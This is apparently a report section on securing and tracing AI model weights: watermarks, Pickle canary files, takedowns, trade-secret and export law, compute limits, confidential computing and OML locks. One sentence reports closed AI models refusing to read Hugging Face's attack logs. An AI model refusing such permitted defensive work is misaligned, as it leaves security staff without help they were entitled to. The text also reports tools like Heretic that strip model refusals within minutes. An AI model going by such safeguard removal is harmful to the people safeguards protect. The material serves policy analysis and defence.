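Other results also fall short of Tardos's guarantee or come from a different setting. *ZK-Trace* (2026) describes marks for models that several monitoring stations train together to detect interference with satellite navigation. In tests with 40 stations, the tracer found the leaker in all 400 trials where one station acted alone. With ten stations, it traced every pair that pooled its copies but did less well against larger groups. *BlackCATT* (2026), which also deals with jointly trained models, found that giving each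 participant a different mark was not enough to trace collusion. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mark that resisted collusion, fine-tuning and quantisation, but resistance to the attacks tested in one paper is a weaker assurance than a proven limit on false accusations.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

The survey by Shao and colleagues includes a benchmark of 149 models, many of which somebody had fine-tuned, quantised or merged. But all eight methods in the benchmark use traces that nobody planted, so its results cannot tell an owner how a planted mark will fare. For that, the evidence comes mostly from researchers testing their own schemes:

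| Mark | What happened to the model | Share of the mark recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 secret questions | Fine-tuning on instructions | 77% |
| 8,192 secret questions | Fine-tuning on instructions | over 60% |
| LineageMark, four marks | Storage at 8 bits | 100% |
| LineageMark, four marks | Storage at 4 bits | over 90% |
| LineageMark, four marks | Random removal of 40% of weights | 100% |
| LineageMark, four marks | Random removal of 60% of weights | 84–100% |

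An owner does not need to recover the whole mark. If 77% of the answers to 1,024 secret questions still match, the match cannot be a coincidence. Nasery and colleagues raised the figure to 97% by leaving out the steps that protect the model's other abilities, but the model's benchmark score then fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

Other fine-tuning data can do more damage to a mark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares a new scheme with two earlier ones based on secret questions, using three models fine-tuned on chat data. One earlier scheme lost its mark in all three models. The other kept 40% of it in the largest model and nothing in the two smaller ones. The new scheme kept its mark in every test. An owner cannot know what data a thief will use, so a good result on one dataset is limited evidence that a mark will survive.

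The mark also becomes harder to recover in full when training uses a higher learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. As the LineageMark researchers raised the rate, they still recovered the whole mark at 10<sup>−5</sup>, but only 91% of it at 10<sup>−4</sup> and 78% at 10<sup>−2</sup>. Training at 10<sup>−2</sup> would probably damage the model as well, although the researchers do not report by how much.

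Zhang and colleagues did not test LineageMark on merged models, but we can roughly estimate the effect because the sum *z* in a merged model is the weighted average of the sums in its parents. If the marked parent has a sum of 0.5 and the other parent −0.2, an equal merge has a sum of 0.15, and the bit survives. If the other parent has −0.9, the merge has −0.2, and the bit flips. A majority vote across copies of the same bit in other matrices may correct the error, but a merge in which the marked model contributes only 10% would probably lose many bits.

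All these tests concern changes that people make for ordinary reasons. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a host who tries to avoid recognition can defeat most of the recent schemes they examined while keeping the model useful to customers.

### Canary files

The marks described so far are useful only once somebody has found a suspicious copy, but a canary file can alert its owner as soon as an intruder loads it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make one with Pickle, a Python file format that can contain both numbers and program code that runs when somebody loads the file.

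A security engineer registers a unique internet address with Thinkst, a company that runs an alert service. The engineer then adds code to a model file so that loading the file triggers a lookup of this address, and leaves the file in private storage where authorised users would have no reason to touch it. In NVIDIA's example, the file has the inviting name "super_secret_model". When an intruder copies the file and loads it, their computer looks up the address in the internet's directory system (DNS), and Thinkst alerts the owner. The model still works normally, so the intruder may not notice.

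An engineer can put the same code into a real model to track where people load it. NVIDIA suggests that the code could also collect details about the computer it runs on, which would give investigators more information than a single query.

The method fails if the file cannot contain code. Safetensors, a widely used format that NVIDIA itself describes as more secure, stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading the file runs no code. Owners who want a canary in their real model files would have to keep using a format that exposes their staff to malicious code. A careful thief can also extract the numbers from a Pickle file without running the code and save them as safetensors.

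Even if the code runs, it cannot send a query without a network connection. Canaries are therefore most likely to catch an intruder who opens files carelessly on a connected machine. An alert could let the owner close the security gap before the intruder takes anything more valuable, but the lack of an alert is no evidence that the files are safe.

### From the leaked copy to the leaker

Suppose a developer finds its model on a file-sharing site and reads customer 417's label in the weights. If false matches are rare enough, the developer knows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. Customer 417 may have done so, but could also be the victim of a theft. Liu and colleagues assume that a thief may have obtained the weights under a licence, extracted them from a product that contains the model, or exploited a weakness in the supply chain.

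Even if the leak came from inside the customer's company, management may not have known about it. Mistral blamed the miqu leak on a customer's employee, whom a label for each company would not have identified. The developer could give every authorised person a separate copy, but somebody else might use that person's account or computer. Investigators would still need evidence such as access logs, witness statements or messages, though they could use the label to decide whose records to ask for first.

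Customers also have reason to question the developer's evidence, because a developer that assigns the labels can usually produce any customer's copy, and one of its employees could leak it. *ZK-Trace* registers each participant's secret code and lets a third party check the evidence. In its tests, the check accepted the legitimate participant and rejected every forgery. This helps against false claims about whose code is in a copy, but a stolen copy contains the customer's genuine code and would still pass.

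A thief may also add a second mark and claim to be the model's real owner. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* calls this an ambiguity attack. A dated record of the original mark, filed with an independent party before the release, would help a court decide who marked the model first.

If the developer finds no label in a leaked copy, it cannot rule out its recipients, since one of them may have removed the label. *BlackCATT* raises the possibility that a participant in joint training leaks an earlier version of the model, which performs less well but carries a weaker mark. An intruder who steals the weights from the developer's own systems, as happened to NovelAI, may get a master copy that does not yet carry a recipient's label.

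## What can be done about a copy once it is found?

Once a developer finds a copy of its model, its options depend on who has it. The developer can ask a hosting site to delete the files, sue a company that uses them, warn the cloud provider whose computers run them, or help the police look for a thief. All of these require a known person or company to put pressure on, so none of them can erase a copy on a private disk that nobody knows about.

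### Takedown notices

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can send a host a notice that identifies the copied work and the page where it appears. The host does not have to judge the claim. The law shields it from damages over its user's upload if it removes the page promptly, but it may lose that protection if it ignores the notice. If the uploader replies with a counter-notice, the host restores the page after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues first. Hugging Face's policy provides for both notices and counter-notices, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms of service.

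An uploader who contests a takedown must send a counter-notice that gives their name and address and consents to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. An anonymous leaker will rarely want to do this, so a developer can often get a page removed even with a doubtful copyright claim. Meta got some LLaMA pages removed from GitHub this way, but it could not remove the torrent, which had no host to notify.

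The EU's Digital Services Act also requires European hosts to accept notices about other kinds of illegal content. A developer whose weights were stolen could probably use such a notice to report the theft of a trade secret, without making a copyright claim.

### Who owns the copyright in weights?

The law is unsettled on whether a developer owns any copyright in its weights. US copyright protects original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. People write the training code and choose the data, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers in the file. The cost of training does not help the developer's case. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not create copyright and denied protection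 to the listings in a telephone directory.

Developers can reply that their choices of data and training methods shaped the result. They can also point out that programmers own the machine code that a compiler automatically produces from their programs. But that machine code is a translation of instructions that a person wrote, which a model's weights are not.

The best-known court decisions about weights concern other people's copyright in works that the developer used for training. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London ruled that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. A week later, in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the weights therefore contained reproductions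 of them. The facts differed, and both were first-instance decisions, which appeal courts can overturn. Neither court decided whether the developer owned its weights.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter might have a clearer copyright claim against someone who distributes a leaked model than the company that trained it does.

### What hosts remove on their own

A host can also delete a model because it breaks the site's rules, whoever owns the copyright. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face bans all sexual material involving minors, requires uploaders to reduce certain risks before they publish, and can remove other content or suspend accounts at its discretion. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes how anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion on its page. This lets the uploader respond, but it would also draw attention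 to a leaked file while people could still download it.

Hosts find models harder to judge than pictures or text, because most models can do both harmful and harmless things. Under GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, staff look at how a project is configured and marketed, what it links to and what help its maintainers give users. Hugging Face also decides case by case, and said in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it weighs the tensions in each context.

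In practice, hosts leave many copies online. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that somebody has removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. The 6,500 were about 0.2% of the 2.9 million repositories on the site that month. The count excludes models without safeguards whose uploaders did not use the tags.

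WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models in May that had been "abliterated", or altered to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. One reason for the apparent growth is Heretic, a free program that does this after two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the station that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to do it.

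Hugging Face could easily delete every model with these tags, but uploaders would then stop using the tags, and the site would have to test models for missing safeguards. Anyone with the original weights could also run Heretic again. Deletion would still make such models harder to find for people who do not know how to make them. Many open-weight licences allow users to modify the model, so these derivatives are often lawful and cannot be removed on copyright grounds.

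Hosts can also miss serious harm from image models. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests by AI Forensics, a European research group, of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get around safeguards.

When a host does act, users may move the files elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The payment processors evidently had power over Civitai, which needed them to do business, but not over the people who already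 had the files.

### Suing a company that uses the copy

A company that builds a product on a model is easier to act against than an anonymous uploader because it has an address, assets and customers, and a court can order it to stop. The legal basis for a claim depends on whether the developer published the weights or kept them secret.

For published weights, the developer would rely on its licence. If it owns copyright in the weights, it can sue anyone who copies them outside the licence terms, even someone who never read the terms. If it does not, the licence is only a contract and binds those who accepted it. A company that downloaded a derivative labelled with the permissive MIT licence could argue that it never agreed to the original terms. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives often carry a different licence from their parents, so this defence could be common.

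Developers of secret weights can use trade-secret law, which does not require a human author. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not have it. Weights on guarded servers fit this description well. The owner can sue the thief and anyone who uses the weights while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained them improperly. Courts can award damages, forbid further use and, in extraordinary cases, order a seizure without warning the holder.

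Trade secret protection weakens once a leak spreads. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), an industry group tried to stop Andrew Bunner from posting a program that defeated DVD copy protection. A California appeals court refused a preliminary injunction, largely because the program had already spread so widely that the information in it was probably no longer secret. By that reasoning, a developer that gets its weights removed within an hour may keep its trade secret, but one whose weights have circulated as a torrent for weeks has probably lost it. The thief would still owe damages for destroying the secret, but people who downloaded the file later might owe nothing.

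A lawsuit can also make lineage tests possible when the defendant has not published its weights. These tests need access to both models, and in a US civil case each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, so the developer's experts may be able to examine the defendant's weights.

Regulators can require an identified company to delete a model. Under a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. That case was about misleading consumers, not stolen weights. A regulator that orders deletion still has to trust, or check, that the company has not kept a copy.

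### Pursuing the thief

Criminal law does not depend on who owns copyright in the weights. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer and take any kind of information. Prosecutors can also charge theft of a trade secret, which carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. If the suspect is a former employee, the company can usually also sue under the employment contract.

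Prosecutors first need a suspect they can identify and arrest. State-backed hackers often work in countries that will not extradite them. The threat of prison may deter an employee with a home and family in California, but it will do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer. A conviction also does not remove any copies the thief has passed on.

### Export rules for weights

A government can try to keep weights from leaving the country. The United States briefly had a rule for this but did not put it into practice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It created a new category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

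BIS explained how to count operations. For a simple network, training takes about

$$\text{operations} = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training examples, or tokens for a language model. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce an answer and four to work out how the weights should change. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would reach 10<sup>26</sup> after about 17 trillion tokens.

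Exporters would have needed a licence for any destination. BIS planned to approve most applications to export to 18 listed US partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and to refuse most others. It said it was this strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could have permanent access to everything the model can do, and because it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading after a single diversion.

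The rule also covered modified copies. Anyone could fine-tune a published model freely unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a quarter of the training needed to match the best published model. For distillation, BIS sometimes counted the teacher model's training too. If a company trained a student model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, mostly on unpublished answers from a secret teacher that had taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The student's weights would therefore have needed a licence, even though its own training was far below the limit.

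None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the chip rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed category 4E091. Even if BIS had enforced the original rule, it would mainly have affected where honest companies stored their weights, because thieves would not apply for licences.

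China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry, by contrast, proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on any of several measures.

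The parameter limit matters most for now. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October, but it found four with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so by the 6*ND* formula it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A limit based only on operations can therefore miss a very large model.

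| | US rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights covered | Unpublished, at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two trillion parameters or top-ten performance |
| Weights already published | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use through an API | Not covered | Not covered |
| Status in early December 2026 | Never enforced, now withdrawn | Proposal, with temporary registration in force |

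China's export control exemption covers technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers "or other means", according to the translation in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). It is unclear whether a leak counts as "other means". If it does, a thief who posted restricted weights online could free everyone else from the export control.

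New open releases above the limits would still need a licence, but it would be automatic. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, published by Global Times, says exporters could proceed once they had registered. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreigners through an API or app would not. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rule is issued, because already published weights are exempt.

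The public could comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the amendment as a proposal on 3 December. Until the ministries adopt a final list, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies, and must also register exports that were under way on 16 October. Registration could eventually give the Chinese government a list of foreign companies that received restricted weights under contract, but not of the people those companies passed them to.

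### Duties to report a theft

Authorities can respond to a theft only if they know about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this provision would not require a company to report a foreign spy agency's theft of its best model if nobody had been hurt.

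The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter. Developers who sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most powerful models, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which itself requires reports of serious incidents.

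Reports under either system go to officials, not the public, so outsiders may not hear about a theft. Officials could use the reports to warn other developers or look for the stolen copy.

### Limits on computing power

Running a large model takes expensive chips, which many people rent. If a developer learns that a stolen copy is running in a commercial data centre, it can ask the provider to suspend the customer. The provider can do this within minutes, without waiting for a court to decide who owns the weights. But the provider must first know about the copy, and ordinary customer checks identify only who is renting the computers, not which files they load.

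US rules increasingly require checks on customers. Under a January 2026 chip export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters to show that the recipient will screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The rule of 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote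 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and counts 22 countries in the main group, with Macau treated the same way.

The rule also applies to chips already in use. According to National Law Review, data centres that were providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

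A limit of 750 chips can slow a company that wants to train a large model or serve millions of users. It does little to stop someone from running a single copy:

| Copy | H100 chips needed to hold the weights | Share of the 750-chip limit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 1 | 0.1% |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 2 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 14 trillion parameters, 4 bits, as claimed for Numbat | 97 | 13% |

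A Chinese company could run 37 copies of Kimi K3 on rented H100s and stay below the limit. Someone running a small model on a home computer never goes through a data centre's customer check. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it does not cover an American criminal group with stolen weights but may cover a Chinese company that trains its own model.

The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

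### The dispute over releases that nobody can recall

Because all these responses leave some copies out of reach, people disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Those who urge caution argue that a developer that waits can still publish later, but cannot undo a release if someone then discovers a dangerous use. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models were getting almost as good as the leading closed ones, and that frontier capability was therefore available to anyone "with no guardrails". His company sells protection against attackers, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but Stokel-Walker's count supports his point about safeguards.

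Defenders of openness reply that delaying a release also does harm that can't be undone. In its 2025 rule, BIS listed some of those who benefit from open weights: small research groups that study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies that build translation tools, and governments that want to examine the risks for themselves. BIS noted that if the weights stay closed, the only people who can use them are the developer, its chosen partners and anyone who has stolen them. When closed models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs, the company used its own copy of the open model GLM 5.2 instead.

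In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another US Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. BIS followed this advice six months later. It judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now", partly because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones.

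Only part of that judgement still holds. ChinaTalk puts the most heavily trained Chinese models at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, still well below the threshold, yet open models have come much closer to closed ones in ability. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to whether a release is safe. Marginal risk, the measure the Stanford policy brief proposed, is a better one. Holding a model back achieves very little if it adds very little to what people can already do with published models. But the case for waiting is strong if the model could give many more people the ability to make a biological weapon, because none of the legal or technical responses would retrieve the copies. A staged release, like the one Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, gives testers time to look for such abilities before the developer loses control of the weights.

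### How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

A stolen model gives its holder less of an advantage as others catch up. BIS accounted for this in its rule by exempting any closed model weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would have cause to divert it. If open models trail closed ones by six months, someone who steals a new closed model has about six months before open models match it. If the developer delays the leak by four months, as Mistral may have done with miqu by keeping its list of customers short, the thief has only about two months left.

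But a thief can use those six months to find security flaws, train a better model on the stolen one's outputs, or fine-tune the copy to keep up with newer models for longer. And chips get cheaper, so a small group may later be able to run a copy that only a large company could run at first.

Some of a stolen model's abilities become less dangerous as defenders adapt. If software companies use newer models to find and fix flaws in their products, an old model will find fewer to exploit, although many systems go unpatched for years. The ability to help make a pathogen stays dangerous much longer, because people can't be protected from a new disease as quickly as software can be patched. If an openly available model has the same ability, the stolen copy adds little to the risk that the open model already poses.

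## Can weights be locked so that a copied file is useless?

A developer can keep some control over weights it sends to others by encrypting them first and giving the key only to machines it approves. The usual encryption standard, AES with a 256-bit key, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. A thief who copies only the encrypted file therefore gets nothing usable, and the developer has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights.

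Weights are hard to lock because a chip needs to read them to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on an ordinary server, the weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and anyone who controls the operating system or has physical access to the machine can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the software in a protected area of the chip that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read.

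### From the encrypted file to the running model

Suppose a hospital wants to run a closed model on servers in its own building. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the main steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the file, but not the key.
2. The hospital's server starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The processor calculates a hash of the software in it, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
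3. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports on their hardware and software. This is called attestation. Each GPU signs with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory and that no software can read.
4. A checking service compares the reports with a list of approved configurations. If they match, a key server sends the key into the protected machine.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights and runs the model.

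An administrator at the hospital could try to change the software in step 2 so that it saves the decrypted weights to a disk. But that would change the software's hash, so the reports would no longer match the list and the key server would not release the key. The same protection is also supposed to keep the developer from reading the hospital's patient records.

The protection used to slow models down considerably. Nvidia's best reported result is now 98% of normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* found that changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown.

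### What refusing the key does

If the developer later has a dispute with the hospital or learns of a theft, it can tell the key server to stop releasing the key. The effect depends on the state of each copy.

An encrypted file that nobody has opened stays useless as long as the key is secret. If an employee takes the file home on a disk, the computer there cannot produce an acceptable report, and after the refusal neither can a new server at the hospital. Anyone who has extracted the key can decrypt every file locked with it, so a developer can limit the damage by using a different key for each customer.

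According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so refusing the key later does not by itself stop a copy that is already running. The copy can keep running until the server restarts, which wipes its memory and forces the software to get the key again. To stop a copy without waiting for a restart, a developer can make the permission expire, for example after 24 hours, and have the protected software delete the weights unless the permission is renewed by the key server. The software then needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back. Shorter permissions stop a copy sooner, but a long failure of the key server would then shut down honest customers.

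Withholding the key does not stop someone who has extracted the weights in readable form. The file needs no authorization and runs on any suitable hardware, like the leaked LLaMA files. Unlike the other two copies, it is permanently beyond the developer's control.

The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard for such locks, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the manifest's public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration therefore shows how the parts should fit together but does not test whether the lock works.

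### Leading models on customers' premises

In April 2025 Nvidia and Google announced that customers would be able to run Google's closed Gemini models in their own data centres. According to Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, the setup combines Google Distributed Cloud, which Google manages on the customer's site, with confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. IT-Online reports that the protection covers the Gemini models as well as the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data.

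According to NVIDIA, Google Distributed Cloud is also available for "air-gapped" sites, which have no connection to outside networks. An outside key server cannot reach such a site, so Google would have to put a key server inside it or set an expiry date for the permission in advance. Either way, Google could not remotely cut off a copy as soon as it learned of a problem.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a similar arrangement for Anthropic's Claude on 2 December 2026. The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and operates the chips, network and storage. OpenAI's models are available in the same way. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* stresses that the customer does not download the model. The customer's staff send requests through an API, as they would to the cloud, but the model runs on computers in their own building. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic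 bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early adopter. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras is still exploring the service, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026).

The protection depends on Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware AWS uses to isolate its customers' work. AWS promises "zero operator access", and Infobae, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that this promise was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. In a 2026 presentation, AWS said that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to the underlying machines or read their memory, and that a security chip guards against physical attacks. AWS also says the system's confidential computing abilities have been independently confirmed.

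Most of what the companies have published concerns the customer's data. They have explained much less about the weights, including who holds the key and whether Anthropic could withhold the key without AWS. But Anthropic may not need a sophisticated lock as long as AWS operates the machines, because AWS can end the service, much as it could in its own cloud.

Developers can have less control over models installed on government systems. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it. According to Newsday, the filing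 was meant to rebut the government's claim that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore had a motive to stress its lack of control, though a false statement to the court would have been risky. Encryption and protected chips may keep outsiders from stealing a copy installed this way, but the developer can stop the copy from running only if it has kept some control over the encryption key.

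### Models on phones

A phone maker that puts a model on its devices hands the weights to hundreds of millions of people. Apple's 2025 technical report describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its phones and stores most weights in 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 GB in total. Apple also offers developers a toolkit for training adapters on their own computers, which requires a copy of the model, so Apple relies at least partly on licence terms rather than secrecy. Google's documentation for Gemini Nano, its small model for Android, mainly describes how the system protects the user's data. Google also put a version in the desktop Chrome browser, and in 2024 users found the file on their disks and uploaded copies to Hugging Face.

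App makers can lock their own models more tightly by encrypting them, which Apple has supported since 2020. The phone fetches the key from Apple's servers when the app first loads the model, then stores the key so the model can run offline. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular apps and found that 41% of those with machine-learning models left them entirely unprotected. They could also use simple methods to extract the models from 66% of the apps that did have some protection.

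Researchers have designed stronger locks for phones and similar devices. In *Tessera* (2026), each device has a private key fused into its chip and a matching public key that anyone may know. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key *k*, then prepares a small package for each device:

$$B = \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(k \,\|\, H)$$

Here *pk* is the device's public key, *H* is a hash that identifies the approved app, and the bars mean that the developer joins the two numbers. A copy of the package is useless on another phone because that phone lacks the matching private key. On the intended phone, the protected part of the chip opens the package and checks *H* before it uses *k*, so another app cannot use the model.

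Many phones and home computers have a protected area that is too small or slow to run a whole model. *Amulet* (2025) therefore decrypts the weights in the protected area, disguises them mathematically, and runs most of the computation on the ordinary GPU using the disguised weights. Some earlier designs disguise only part of the model, and *MirageNet* (2026) warns that a thief can keep the readable weights and retrain only the rest.

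### OML and the idea of a locked open model

The designs so far suit a developer that picks its customers or controls the devices. A proposal by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, OML, aims to provide the same control over files that anyone may download. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", meaning that people can run the model on their own machines, the owner gets paid, and the model works well only for authorised uses.

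In the ideal version, a user with a question *x* first calculates a short code *h*(*x*) from it and sends only the code to the model's owner. The owner uses a secret key to turn the code into a permission token that works only for that question. The downloaded model answers normally if given a valid token and poorly otherwise.

The obvious way to build this is to add a few lines of software that check the token before running the model. Cheng and colleagues point out that the holder can find those lines and delete them. The check has to be so deeply mixed into the model's calculations that removing it is about as hard as training the model again. They describe four ways to attempt this, plus a fifth design, OML 1.0, that only catches unauthorised use afterwards:

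| Variant | What the owner does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Mixes the check into the model and scrambles the code | Nobody manages to untangle it |
| Protected hardware | Decrypts and runs the model only inside a protected chip | The chip maker's protection works |
| Computing on encrypted data | Lets users run an encrypted model whose answers only the owner can decrypt | Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve |
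| Melange | Protects the most important parts with hardware or encryption and scrambles the rest | Every part's protection works |
| OML 1.0 | Plants secret questions and answers and fines hosts that do not report use | Hosts have more to lose than to gain by cheating |

Obfuscation barely slows the model and is available now, but its security is unproven. Computing on encrypted data has the strongest proof of security, but Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. An answer that normally takes two seconds would take between half an hour and more than two days. The user also loses some privacy, because the owner has to decrypt every answer and could read it.

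In their 2024 paper, Cheng and colleagues considered protected hardware impractical for large models because no suitable GPUs were on the market. Nvidia's newer chips have removed that obstacle. Melange would use such hardware sparingly, but it must avoid the weakness that *MirageNet* describes in partly protected models.

None of these can be perfect. Cheng and colleagues proved that no scheme is safe against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, since the answers alone are enough to reconstruct what the model does. For a more realistic attacker, they showed that the number of answers sufficient to train an imitation grows in proportion to

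$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where *d* measures the model's complexity, *ε* is the error the attacker will tolerate and *δ* is the chance that the attempt fails. An imitation with half the error takes about four times as many answers. An owner who wants to prevent distillation therefore has to ration answers even to paying users.

Cheng and colleagues built and tested OML 1.0, which is not a lock. It uses secret questions and answers like those that Nasery and colleagues planted in Llama. Companies that host the model for others sign a licence, leave a deposit and report every use. Testers then send secret questions to the hosts' public services. If a planted answer comes back and the host has not reported the use, the host loses its deposit. When a host hides a share *α* of its traffic, the chance that *n* secret questions catch it is

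$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$$

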